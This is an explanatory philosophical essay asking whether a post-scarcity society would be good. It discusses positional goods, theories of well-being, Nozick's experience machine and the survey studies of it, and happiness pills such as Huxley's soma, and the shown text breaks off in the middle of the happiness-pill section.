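# Would a Post-Scarcity Society Be Good? Bliss, the Removal of Desire and a World Without Work

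## What a post-scarcity society is, and how life in it could be judged

A post-scarcity society is one in which material goods and services are so abundant that nobody lacks what they need. Medieval Europeans imagined such a place, the Land of Cockaigne, where food never ran out and nobody had to work. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that almost every culture has imagined a similar land of plenty. He adds that people with full fridges and free weekends already have much of what the medieval peasant dreamed of, but that most of them would no longer consider it a fantasy come true.

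Modern versions of the idea rely on machines to do all the necessary work. Technology also adds a possibility that the old stories lacked. Instead of supplying what people want, it might change what they feel and want until what they have is enough. Philosophers have explored both routes through imagined cases, such as a machine that gives perfect but unreal experiences, a pill for lasting happiness, and a life without desire. These cases seem to give people everything they could ask for, yet many readers still recoil from them. Bostrom presents the puzzle as a series of small steps. The present world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia, but if one keeps adding improvements of that sort, the result at some point stops being attractive.

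### Post-scarcity, post-work, post-instrumental

Writers often use "post-scarcity" loosely. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, for instance, applies the label to a scenario in which technology does all economically valuable work at near-zero cost, which is a claim about jobs as well as supply. A post-work society is one in which nobody has to do paid work in order to live, and a society can be post-scarcity without being post-work. For example, a town could have ample housing, food and medicine, and every adult could have a well-paid job and buy these things out of wages. Nobody there would lack anything they need, but a baker who stopped working would have trouble paying the rent after some months.

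Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a more radical condition that he calls post-instrumental, in which human effort serves no practical purpose, not even self-improvement. A pensioner with a secure income doesn't need to earn, but she still has to brush her teeth, and if she wants to speak Spanish she has to study it. A society of people in her position would be post-work but not post-instrumental. To become post-instrumental, it would need technology that did for her the things she now has to do herself. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, mentions two of Bostrom's illustrations: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and brain editing that installs new skills without study. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of every other use for effort "deep redundancy", and he regards the shallow kind as a fairly superficial problem by comparison.

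Full automation is an assumption here, and forecasts of it differ widely. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date soon after 2100. He doubts that automation can ever be complete, because people at a concert are paying partly to see humans play. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls the automation of commodity production "a big if", whereas Bostrom said in 2024 that the timelines for advanced AI look fairly short.

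### What abundance would leave scarce

In an example from Bostrom, two billionaires each want to own the longest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first must build again, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy both. The economist Fred Hirsch made such goods famous as "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). People value them for the place they give their owner relative to others, or because others cannot have them too. According to the Social Science Library's summary, Hirsch argued that growth cannot satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

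Bostrom argues that work could end even if somebody, like the billionaire with the shorter yacht, always wanted more. If machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, the billionaire cannot catch up by taking a job, so he stays unemployed and his want goes unmet.

Other things would stay scarce even if nobody competed for rank. Forethought's list includes natural beaches and historical artefacts. A woman may want a house on the bay where she grew up without caring whether it impresses anyone. A perfect copy of the bay elsewhere wouldn't be what she wants, because it would be a different place.

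The attention of particular people is scarce in the same way. A machine might teach a child the piano better than any human could, but if she wants her father to listen, only he can do that, and he still has only twenty-four hours in a day. Imas extends the point to all goods that people value partly because a human provided them. He reports experiments, run with Kristof Madarász, in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others would be excluded from getting it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In a further experiment, people valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, and an AI-generated print 21 per cent more. The participants live with ordinary scarcity, so the results do not show how much exclusivity would matter to people who had never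 gone without. They do suggest that the desire for exclusivity is separate from any need for the product.

Trammell thinks the human premium may shrink anyway. Enjoying what other people make takes time, and he says he would pay not to watch most films because he has better uses for the hours. If machines offer experiences that are better in every respect except that no human made them, people may turn down human performances even when they are free. On this view, human attention would stay as limited as it is now, but fewer people would want it.

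Political power is the scarce good with the most at stake. Influence over a shared decision has a fixed total, so if one member of a committee of nine gets three extra votes, the other eight have less influence, however rich they all are. Abundance could make the distribution of power worse. Trammell argues that once machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners, and the future will probably be extremely unequal. He counts the concentration of influence among the main reasons to worry about this inequality. People who live on the output of machines they don't own may be very comfortable but have no say in whether the supply continues.

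Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch saw positional goods everywhere. Only 500 people can run a Fortune 500 company, but the number of companies, and of good jobs within them, is not fixed. That seems right about most of economic life, and a society can also create more ways to excel, so that someone who loses at chess runs the best choir in the district. The bay, the father's evening and the committee would still remain scarce. Their scarcity doesn't make "post-scarcity" a contradiction, because the term concerns needs, and a society may meet every need while leaving many wants unmet.

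### Good for whom, fair to whom, worth choosing by whom

Calling a post-scarcity society good can mean that life in it would be good for the person living it (well-being), that the society would be just, or that people alive now have reason to bring it about. People arguing about utopia often shift between these meanings, but a society that is good in one sense may not be good in the others.

Whether a society is just is a separate question from whether its members' lives go well. If one family owned all the machines and treated everyone else generously, people might be healthy and cheerful, and their lives might well be good for them. Few would call the arrangement just, since everyone outside the family would depend on its goodwill. A fair society could also be one where everyone is bored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* draws the same distinction for a single act.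 Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. The distinction also matters for policy. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, the philosopher Michael Plant allows that justice may require us to respect people's own views of what makes their lives go best, even where overriding those views would leave them better off.

Choosing to move from our present society to a post-scarcity one is like emigrating. Someone may agree that another country is well run and that the people who grew up there have good lives, and still have reason to stay where her friends and half-finished work are. Bostrom similarly says of utopias that people's goals depend on their present situation, so a world where none of those goals applies can seem to them like somebody else's life. The transition also involves losses and dangers, which a description of the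 finished society leaves out.

Some philosophers would resist separating the questions like this. Welfarists hold that only well-being ultimately matters, and utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, judge justice and choice by their effect on that total. But the total includes everyone affected, including people harmed in the transition, so even a utilitarian cannot judge the society by one contented inhabitant. Welfarists also disagree about how well-being should be distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of equality can claim to care only about well-being and still give priority to the people who have least of it.

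### Ends and means

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts wealth, the standard example of a mere means, with well-being, which concerns what is intrinsically good for someone. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood gives an example of a means that loses its value. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there, but she has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls.

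Abundance does the same to many activities by delivering their results without the effort. Nobody would miss brushing their teeth. But a gardener may enjoy digging as well as want vegetables, and free vegetables remove only one of her reasons to garden. A job can provide a wage, company and a chance to use a skill. Whether its disappearance is a loss depends on which of these had value apart from the money, and people are not always sure. Heathwood describes a father who longs to see top marks on his son's school report. The marks may matter to him only as a means to the boy's future, yet it seems natural to count their arrival as good for the father in its own right.

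### One contented life, judged three ways

In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of what is intrinsically good for a person into three families, and most philosophers still use his scheme. The three families imply different judgements of the kind of life that abundance makes possible. Suppose a hypothetical woman, Joan, has machines that bring her meals and keep her healthy. She spends most days on her balcony, where she enjoys watching the street. She has everything she wants. She has made nothing, has learned little since school, and knows her neighbours only well enough to nod to them.

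Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person who lives it. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration, so we can multiply the two for each experience and add the results. In an invented example, Joan averages 2 units of pleasure a day for 30,000 days, which totals 60,000. A surgeon lives just as long but has 6 units on half her days and minus 3 on the rest, so she averages 1.5 a day and totals 45,000. By this measure Joan has the better life, and her idleness does not count against it.

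The same arithmetic implies that a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a very fulfilling human life, which many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares eighty years of such a human life with the life of an oyster that feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as we like. If the human life is worth 100,000 units and the oyster gains a hundredth of a unit a day, the oyster's total is higher after a little over 27,000 years. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill instead held that pleasures differ in quality, so that no quantity of the lower kind equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare, and on his view Joan's balcony may be worth rather little. Critics usually object that Mill has then given up hedonism, because something other than pleasantness makes some pleasures better than others.

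On the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Joan has no frustrated desires, but how well her life goes depends on which version of the theory we use. If we add up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, Joan's total is modest because her desires are few and mild. If we ask which life she most wants to lead as a whole, and it is this one, she could not do better. A third version counts what she would want if she were fully informed. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener, and Joan may be in his position. But even if an informed Joan would want to play the cello, a cello might not do the actual Joan any good, as Heathwood points out about similar cases. The theory also has trouble with desires that somebody has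 adapted or manipulated, which would be a significant problem in a society that can edit desires.

Objective-list theory says that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure may be on the list as well, so Joan's life need not be bad. But it lacks most of the goods on the list, and the theory implies that she is worse off without them even though she does not miss them. Critics find this high-handed. Plant quotes Peter Railton, who thought it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" that it might fail to engage the person at all. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge or friendship benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it. On this view, Joan would gain nothing from a friendship she found tedious, but she would still be worse off than someone who had friends and loved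 them. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so an objective-list theorist can think that Joan is wasting her life and also that nobody may interfere with it.

Plant discusses a painter who is almost Joan's opposite. He is poor, miserable and repeatedly rejected by galleries, but he judges that his life is going better than it would if he became an accountant. If accountancy would make him happier, a hedonist has to say he is mistaken. Abundance would end his poverty but not the rejection, because he would still lack the attention of people who are free to look at something else.

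## The experience machine: a perfect life that is not real

A machine that controlled the painter's experiences could give him the attention too. He would see crowds at his exhibitions and read admiring reviews, although no gallery had taken his work and the critics did not exist. The same machine could supply the childhood bay and the father listening at the piano. If people care only about how their lives feel, technology could get around almost all the scarcities that remain despite abundance. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the machine as a thought experiment to show that people care about more than how their lives feel.

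### Nozick's two versions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She picks her experiences in advance and comes out every two years. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he makes the choice permanent. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and anyone short of ideas can consult a library of suggestions. Users forget that they have entered, and they can let the machine choose some outcomes at random so that they can still be surprised.

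Nozick rules out several easy reasons to refuse. The machine works perfectly, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. He also sets aside doubts about whether there is a real world and whether we could know it. He is not comparing the machine with a life of torture, which almost anyone would leave. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, quotes Nozick as asking whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, because only how a life feels from the inside matters.

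Nozick thought that plugging into the experience machine would not be good, for three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He compared plugging in to suicide. Third, the machine limits us to a human-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper.

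The second reason seems to depend on how the machine works. If it scripts the woman's choices as well as her surroundings, she never decides anything, and it is hard to see how she could be brave. But if it simulates only her surroundings, and she stands up to what she believes is a real bully, she has arguably shown real courage. Nozick's other two reasons apply to both machines, because she has not protected anybody in either one.

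### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

The experience machine is meant as an objection to any theory on which only a person's mental states make her life go better or worse, such as hedonism, the best known. A hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize is good for the winner, but only because of the pleasure it brings. For a hedonist, someone who falsely believed she had won, and enjoyed it as much, would be just as well off.

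The simplest argument from the machine is that most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is therefore false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this argument is invalid because it infers what is valuable from what people value. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone who does not care about it is making a mistake.

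In a talk on the machine, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give another deductive version. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect; they would not; therefore hedonism is false. The logic is now valid, but the first premise is doubtful because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, not of what they will choose. Stevenson credits the philosophers Alex Barber and Fred Feldman with observing that people who disbelieve hedonism would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true.

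A better argument treats the refusals as evidence. Weijers and Nicholls take it from earlier work by Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten, and in outline it goes like this:

1. As far as inner experience is concerned, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
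4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in this way is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Nozick stipulates the first premise, surveys can test the second, and the fifth is a definition. The third and fourth are inferences to the best explanation, and a better explanation can defeat them. For example, someone who sees a wet street may reasonably infer that it has rained, but she loses her reason to think so if she notices a cleaning lorry at the corner.

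A rival explanation is that people refuse the machine because they are pursuing pleasure. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality, so that desire is not evidence that anything besides pleasure is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausible as a complete account, since people who refuse the machine appear to be turning pleasure down. It accepts a weaker version, in which some people may refuse because the moment of plugging in would be distressing, just as some put off going to the dentist although they know they will be better off for it.

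### How many people refuse, and what they say about it

For decades philosophers judged the thought experiment by their own reactions and those of their students. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists more than two dozen authors who had stated or implied that it refutes hedonism or all theories of its kind. In August 2012 he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven versions. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later used a shorter text and found that 71 per cent preferred reality.

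Many students refused, but their reasons were less impressive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers judged that another 10 per cent had added something to the story. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, or that coming out of the machine every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

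Even so, bad answers of the first two kinds cannot account for the majority against connecting. If we exclude 44 per cent of the 66 refusals, about 37 remain, compared with 13 students who would connect. Some of the excluded answers may also have been good. Weijers classed students' descriptions of the machine as "scary or unnatural" under overactive imagination, but according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

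A similar dispute concerns memory. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw observes that a person of ordinary talents would be puzzled to find herself rivalling Proust. To prevent this, the machine might have to alter her mind so much that she was no longer the same person. A hedonist could then refuse as well, because the pleasure would go to somebody else. The encyclopedia treats this objection as another failure to accept the thought experiment's terms, which implicitly guarantee that she survives. That is a fair reading of Nozick, but somebody considering an actual machine could not rely on that guarantee.

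Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether trained philosophers give more reliable answers than other people and found evidence that they do not. He had noted that some untrained people reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Philosophers also answered inconsistently across versions, and the encyclopedia describes their advantage in consistency as slight. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although family obligations were irrelevant to the question.

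### Attachment to reality, or to the life one already has

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs, may also explain why people refuse the machine. According to a replication by Xiao, Lam and colleagues, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated this bias in controlled experiments in 1988. They gave people hypothetical decisions in two versions, one that presented all the options equally and one that presented one option as the status quo. Nozick's readers face the second kind of decision, because they would have to give up the life they are already living.

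In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the case by asking whether you would leave a machine to which you were already connected. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard put this question to 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, in a study he published in 2010. He asked them all to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated. Among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 13 per cent chose to unplug. The figure was 50 per cent among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 54 per cent among those told nothing about their real lives.

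The figure of 13 per cent represents three students out of 24, all of whom would have woken up in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless gives it as the result of simply reversing Nozick's case, and contrasts it with the large majority who refuse to plug in. Weijers notes that De Brigard never tested Nozick's original case on any of his groups, so the size of the shift between the two cases is uncertain. The fair comparison is with the students who were told nothing about their lives outside the machine, a bare majority of whom preferred reality.

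This is still well below 84 per cent, which suggests that people prefer the life they know. But that bias cannot explain the gap between the prison and Monaco cases, because the machine was the status quo in both. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that many people think reality is good in itself but pleasure is better. Such people would stay in the machine to avoid a cell and might well leave it for a villa. Reversing the case also reverses the bias, which may now inflate the number who stay.

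Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Of the 77 students who read this version, about 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him.

In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers called status quo bias the best explanation for why people refuse the machine. His later work suggests that it is only part of the explanation. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down a difference of 40 percentage points between responses to Nozick's case and Boris's. Removing irrelevant worries while still asking people to choose for themselves accounts for 16 points, asking them to choose for a stranger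 accounts for 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality accounts for another 12. The equal split targets status quo bias most directly but accounts for less than a third of the difference, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias.

De Brigard's students may also have been thinking of the people they would lose. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that anyone who unplugs leaves behind everybody she has ever known. Weijers examined this concern in two online surveys of Americans. In the first, 42 per cent of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that simulated improved versions of their favourite people. The second asked people to imagine that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of 101 people said they should accept.

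Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people. I don't think this supports hedonism, because someone who prefers her actual sister to a more delightful simulation of her values something above pleasure. The second survey is harder to interpret, because a world without friends or family would also be less pleasant, so even a hedonist would have more reason to leave it.

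De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to his explanation and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people already find meaning. But Second Life users can log off and mostly interact with other people, neither of which Nozick's machine allows.

### Two lives that feel exactly the same

Some opponents of hedonism now avoid asking whether anyone would plug in. Roger Crisp, who is himself a hedonist, describes a rich and pleasant life in which someone writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and a second life that feels identical but takes place in a machine. Eden Lin turns the comparison into an argument:

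1. The real life is better for the person who lives it than the simulated one.
2. If hedonism is true, the real life is not better for that person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Neither life changes, so there is no status quo to prefer, and neither contains more pleasure. The case resembles an older one by Shelly Kagan, about a businessman who dies believing that his family loved him and his community respected him, when they were all using him. He felt as good as a man whose family really loved him, but most people think his life went worse.

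Rowland tested the comparison on 81 people recruited online, using a version of Boris's story in which both lives would be equally long and happy. Seventy-three, or 90 per cent, said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had a serious flaw because it offered only two answers, while a hedonist would say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses. Rowland replies that people had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two answers. If they did, at most about eight of the votes for reality came from indifferent people, since the machine got only eight votes.

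Weijers and Nicholls argue against the assumption of an even split. They call reality in this case a "freebie", an extra that a person gets without giving up any pleasure. Suppose that each life contains *h* units of pleasure, and that a woman assigns a probability *p* to reality being good in itself. If it is, it adds *v* units of value. The expected value of the real life is then *h* + *pv*, and the machine life's is *h*. She should choose reality whenever *p* is above zero, even if she is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true.

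To learn how much she values reality, we have to make her give up pleasure for it. If the machine offers *e* extra units of pleasure, she should choose reality only when *pv* is greater than *e*. If *p* is 5 per cent and *v* is 20, reality has an expected worth of 1 unit, so an offer of 2 extra units should be enough to get her into the machine. Weijers and Nicholls add that comparisons in which nothing has to be given up would cause problems for other theories too. Even a firm believer in desire-satisfaction theory, offered two lives with the same number of fulfilled desires, would be foolish not to pick the happier one.

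I think this reply works better against Rowland's survey than against Lin's argument. Rowland asked what Boris should do, and a cautious hedonist can sensibly tell him to take the free extra. Lin's premise is about which life is better. Someone can pick reality to be safe without believing that the real life is better, just as she can insure her house without believing that it will burn down. Weijers and Nicholls answer that choosing, preferring and ranking are equivalent in most cases. If they are right, people's rankings are as suspect as their choices, but they would still need to show that people who consider Kagan's businessman are hedging.

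Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement explains why we prefer the real novelist's life in Crisp's example. She gives the world books and discoveries, while her double in the machine gives it nothing, so we may be admiring her life and mistaking that admiration for a judgement about how well it went for her. This seems a reasonable worry about great novelists, but it has less force if we imagine two recluses who each treasure a single friendship, one genuine and the other a pretence. Neither recluse has contributed more, yet the deceived one still seems worse off.

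### Why desire-satisfaction theory is not safe either

Desire-satisfaction theory seems to explain easily why life in the machine is worse. Most people who want to write a novel want to actually write one, not just seem to, so inside the machine their desire goes unfulfilled even though they never find out. This defence fails for a version of the theory in which people benefit from believing they have what they want, since the machine can supply that belief.

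The standard version, which requires that people actually get what they want, has a different problem. Thirteen of Weijers's 79 students preferred the machine. If they want only to have certain experiences, the theory implies that their lives would be better inside it, just as a theory that counts only mental states does. Anyone who thinks that life in the machine is bad even for those who choose it must therefore reject desire-satisfaction theory as well as hedonism. A defender of the theory can accept this result and say that these people know what they want.

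Forgetting creates a further problem for the desire theory. Suppose one of the thirteen enters Nozick's 1989 machine because he wants to spend his life there. Once inside, he no longer remembers that wish, and he wants to win an election that isn't taking place. The machine frustrates most of the desires he has over the years, but it fulfills his original wish for his life as a whole. The theory needs some way to decide whether to judge his life by that wish or by the sum of his desires.

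Objective-list theorists can count contact with reality, or real friendship and achievement, among the things that make a life good. This matches most people's judgement about the machine, but it does not explain why those things are good for someone who would prefer the machine.

### What survives of Nozick's argument

Surveys about the experience machine do not refute hedonism. People refuse the machine for too many reasons at once for their refusals to settle the matter, and in Boris's case a small majority recommends it. Stevenson argues that respondents were calculating what a person would gain and give up, not reporting direct intuitions about value. He also complains that the surveys did not let people answer that they did not know.

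If people are weighing gains and losses, however, many of them count something besides pleasure. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris, although his life in the machine would be vastly more enjoyable and they were supposed to consider only his own good. Weijers concludes that the result gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. In a later talk, he and Nicholls propose a test that is harder for hedonism to pass. People would rate, from 1 to 10, a very happy life in a machine and a slightly happy one in reality. Unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher, they argue, it would be reasonable to reject hedonism. The forced choice about Boris was a different test, but the roughly 55 per cent who chose the machine for him fall well short of a vast majority.

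Being in touch with the world, and particularly with other people, probably makes a life better for the person living it, though enough pleasure or relief from pain can outweigh it. The main support for this view is the comparison of lives that feel identical, and a hedonist still has to explain why the deceived businessman seems worse off. Whether the things people care about are good for them is also a philosophical question that surveys alone can't settle.

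All these cases concern one person's choice, but Kelly Inglis asked about a whole society. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that produced pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that some participants may have found such bliss boring or disgusting to imagine, and that asking about everyone may invite moral judgements.

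For a post-scarcity society, how much people would give up by choosing reality matters more than the headline figures. Nozick compares the machine with an ordinary life, and in De Brigard's worst case real life was in a prison. Where everyone is already healthy and comfortable, the choice would be more like De Brigard's Monaco case, and people could keep their real friends while giving up much less pleasure.

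## A pill for lasting happiness

Someone who prefers her real friends to simulated ones might still wish she enjoyed their company more, and a drug could do that for her. She would still live in the same house and see the same people, and anything she achieved would be real. Such a pill therefore avoids most of Nozick's objections to the experience machine. But it might leave her as cheerful at a friend's funeral as at a friend's wedding, whereas in the machine her feelings would at least suit the events she believed were happening.

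### From the machine to the pill

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared how people respond to an experience machine and an "experience pill". The machine would give users almost exclusively pleasurable experiences for life, in a tank, without their knowing they were in it. The pill would give the same pleasure to anyone who took it every day for the rest of their life, with no long-term harm to health. In the study, 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Hindriks and Douven also described a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Such a pill might make someone happier by helping her to sleep or concentrate, but her happiness would still depend on how her life went.

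The pill differs from the machine in several ways at once, so the 24-point rise is not a clean measure of how much people value reality. Taking the pill requires no tank or electrodes, involves no deception and doesn't separate families, and most people have swallowed pills before. The amount of pleasure offered probably doesn't explain the rise. When Hindriks and Douven described a machine that would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences, only 26 per cent accepted it.

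The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the pill is a different thought experiment, in which people choose between pleasure and feelings appropriate to their situation. That seems correct, and it makes the refusals more interesting than the rise in acceptance. Nearly half the respondents turned down a harmless drug that would have left everything around them real. Some may have doubted that it was harmless, just as some of Weijers's students expected the machine to break down.

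Others may have worried about becoming a different person. In studies reported by Medical Xpress (2008), young people were less willing to take a drug for social comfort than one for concentration, and their most common reason for refusing a pill was that it would "fundamentally change who I am". In *Happy-people-pills for all*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2011) answers this worry by distinguishing artificial from inauthentic happiness. He argues that happiness from a pill is artificial, but authentic if it reflects the person's own values and decisions. He imagines Suzie, who was born cheerful but wants darker moods so she can paint like Edvard Munch. Her cheerfulness is natural but inauthentic. If someone secretly put a mood drug in a contented man's food, his extra happiness would be both artificial and inauthentic.

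Walker's distinction works for a person who chooses the pill and keeps her values. It is less helpful if the pill also changes her values, because she might then endorse any result.

### Soma and the state that supplies it

The best-known happiness drug is soma, in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). A small dose gets people through an insult or a dull evening, and a larger one sends them on a hallucinatory holiday from which they return without a hangover. But Linda, who comes back to London after years on a reservation in New Mexico, takes so much soma that her doctor expects it to kill her within a month or two, and he lets her continue.

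Soma deals only with the discontent that remains after the state has shaped its citizens. The state grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into five castes, stunting the lower ones by restricting their oxygen. Nurses let the infants of one worker caste crawl towards books and flowers and then give them electric shocks, so they grow up disliking both. Loudspeakers repeat slogans to sleeping children until each child is glad to belong to its caste. These citizens have an extreme form of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available.

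Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, defends all this to Linda's son John, whom the Londoners call the Savage. Mond has read Shakespeare, which the state bans, and he admits that something has been lost. He argues that nobody can write *Othello* in a society too stable to produce people who suffer as Othello does. Instability brings war and misery, he says, while his citizens get what they want and never want what they can't get. He defends the castes as necessary by describing an island that the Controllers settled with 22,000 members of the highest caste. Within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. This evidence is weak even within the novel, because the state had conditioned the settlers to expect high rank.

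John replies that he doesn't want comfort. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond says John is claiming the right to be unhappy. He lists what comes with that right, including disease, hunger and torture, and John says he claims them all.

John shouldn't have accepted Mond's list. A post-scarcity society could cure syphilis without giving up poetry or interfering with anyone's love affairs. Huxley wrote in a 1946 foreword that he had offered John only two alternatives, both bad, and that if he rewrote the book he would add a third, sane one. John has a better point about who decides. A patient can insist on her right to refuse a painkiller without thinking that pain is good for her, and nobody in Mond's London ever had a real chance to refuse.

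Most of what is horrifying about *Brave New World* would remain without soma. The state would still stunt embryos, ban books and exile dissenters to islands. A free country that sold a safer soma in pharmacies would do none of this, but the drug would still cause some trouble, because someone who took a tablet after every quarrel with her husband might never work out what was causing the quarrels.

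In *Brave New World*, soma and the regime do the most harm together. When John throws a crowd of workers' soma rations out of a window and a riot starts, the police spray soma vapour until the rioters are kissing one another. People often notice that an arrangement is unjust because they resent it. A government that controls a drug that makes people content can remove that resentment without correcting the injustice. This would be especially dangerous in a society where most people already lived on the output of machines they did not own.

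### Wanting a drug and enjoying it

Huxley's workers queue eagerly for their soma rations, but neuroscience suggests that this doesn't necessarily mean the drug gives them great pleasure. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. Many people took these areas to be pleasure centres.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since shown that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. To measure liking separately from wanting, he and his colleagues watched rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant areas stopped looking for food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked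 their lips as much as before. In another experiment, electrical stimulation made rats eat greedily, but their faces showed no sign that they enjoyed the food more.

Berridge's explanation is that dopamine mainly makes an animal want things. Liking them depends more on small "hotspots" in the brain, where opioids and related chemicals can intensify the pleasure of a taste. An addict can therefore crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

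The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that a patient known as B-19 pressed a button connected to electrodes in his brain about 1,500 times in three hours, and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath described him as feeling pleasure. Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach noted that the reports never quote him as saying it felt nice, and suggested that each press may mainly have made him want to press again.

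A rat's facial expression is only indirect evidence of what it feels, and wanting and liking may be less separate in people. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine and, on another occasion, one that blocks it. The volunteers enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second. Still, a company that judged its happiness pill by how often customers came back for more, or a government that judged soma by how often people requested it, could easily end up supplying a drug that produces craving rather than happiness.

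### Copying the happiest people

Walker's proposal carries less of this risk because it starts from people who are already happy. He calls them hyperthymic, meaning that they have positive moods and emotions more often than most people. He cites estimates from twin studies that genes account for 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in happiness, and suggests finding out what is distinctive about the happiest 5 or 10 per cent of people and reproducing it with a pill. He estimates that this would cost at most ten billion dollars over ten years.

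His quicker plan was to test existing antidepressants on healthy people. A review he cites found 135 studies of healthy volunteers, with some signs of improved mood, but only 17 lasted longer than two weeks, and these drugs often take several weeks to work. The longer plan also looks harder now than when he wrote. A 2016 genetic study of about 300,000 people, led by Aysu Okbay, found only three variants associated with subjective well-being, each with a tiny effect, so there may be no short list of genes to copy.

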